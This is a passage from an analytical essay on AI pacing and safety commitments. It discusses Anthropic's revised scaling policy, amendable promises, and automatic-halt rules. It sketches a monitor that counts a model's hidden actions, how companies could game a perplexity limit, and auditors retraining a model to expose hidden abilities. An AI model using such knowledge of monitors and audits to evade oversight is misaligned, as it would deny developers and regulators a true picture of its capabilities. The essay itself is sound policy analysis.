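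Anthropic also blamed politics and cost. It said the US government had prioritized competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to provide the protections needed at higher levels. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought that would go against the policy's purpose. Instead, it adopted public goals and promised to grade its own progress towards them.

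Kaplan told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were advancing quickly. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, told the magazine that without fixed thresholds, danger might grow gradually without ever causing alarm.

Critics can reasonably answer that uncertainty had not made the old rule unworkable, because when Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed stronger safeguards, it added them. The promise to pause also covered the case where a company cannot build the necessary protections. Anthropic's best defence is that if it paused alone, less careful companies could take the lead. That problem was foreseeable in 2023, although it may have looked less serious then.

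#### Whether an amendable promise binds

The old policy affected Anthropic's behaviour. The company credits it with encouraging the development of filters against biological and chemical weapons, which it could afford to run. But in May 2025, eight days before activating the new protections, Anthropic narrowed the accompanying security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

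This history suggests that a company keeps a promise it can amend as long as doing so is less damaging than the embarrassment of changing it. Using filters easily meets that condition. A 30-day halt to public access, which would cost Anthropic about $5.5 billion in revenue, probably would not, so the promise was least likely to be kept when a halt was most needed.

Laws on safety frameworks do little to change this. California requires a large developer to publish and justify a material change to its framework, but only within 30 days after making it. A stronger rule would delay any amendment that weakens a halt. If such amendments had taken a year to take effect, Anthropic's old promise would still have applied in November 2026, when the company disclosed that it had met its research threshold.

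Even then, the promise might not have led to a pause, because Anthropic had left the safeguards for its higher levels largely undefined and so had no clear standard to fail. Requiring a year's notice of changes could also keep mistakes in place, such as the threshold for autonomous behaviour that Anthropic later decided should trigger only more testing. An outside body could have the power to approve urgent corrections sooner.

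Anthropic has since slowed some of its training without a preset rule requiring it. Lotz reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure the model's weights and improve the company's alignment work. Amodei said no security incident had caused the delay, so there is no public trigger from which to measure how long Anthropic deliberated. Using a model, Lifland estimates that the delay set back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days because other research continued, though he thinks this estimate is slightly low.

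### False alarms, gaming and rivals

An automatic halt will sometimes stop a safe model. Under the hypothetical rule about hidden actions, suppose a harmless model performs a million tasks a day and sets off the monitor twice a day on average. The count would exceed 5 by chance on about one day in 60, causing about six needless halts a year. If the company instead counted over a week and halted at more than 35, these false alarms would almost disappear, but a dangerous model could run for up to a week before the halt.

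The best way to limit the harm from needless halts is to keep automatic halts short and narrow. A company can tolerate six needless halts a year if each lasts an hour and affects one internal use, but not if each stops all training for a month. It can also require a second, independent measurement before a longer stop. This is harder when a single failure would be catastrophic, because the company might not have time for a second measurement.

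Companies could also manipulate perplexity. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to any text containing that letter. An auditor would notice this at once, but a subtler change to the training data or to how the model splits up text would be harder to classify as cheating.

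Larsen and colleagues reply that auditors would probably catch the worst cases and that the industry could improve the standard over time. Auditors could also retrain a copy of the model to bring out hidden abilities. These measures bring back some human judgement, but a dispute over whether a company has cheated is narrower than one over whether its model could cause a catastrophe. Kaplan's related worry is harder to answer. If a rule limits only pretraining, companies may do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

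Rivals are the most serious difficulty for a company acting alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. A stock exchange avoids this problem by halting every trader at once. A law could likewise halt all American developers, so none would lose ground to another by obeying. It could not stop Chinese developers, but the AI Futures Project argues that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower progress, more than the American lead allows, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

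Progress can also build up during a halt if a company stops training but keeps improving its algorithms. The company can then advance very quickly once the halt ends, and so can a rival that steals the algorithms. Leicht considers it a blunder to halt AI progress and then resume it in a worse position. But a halt can still gain time overall. A company that stopped for six months and recovered four months of lost progress soon after restarting would still be two months behind its original path. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit work on algorithms as well, which would reduce the jump in progress after the halt but give auditors much more to inspect.
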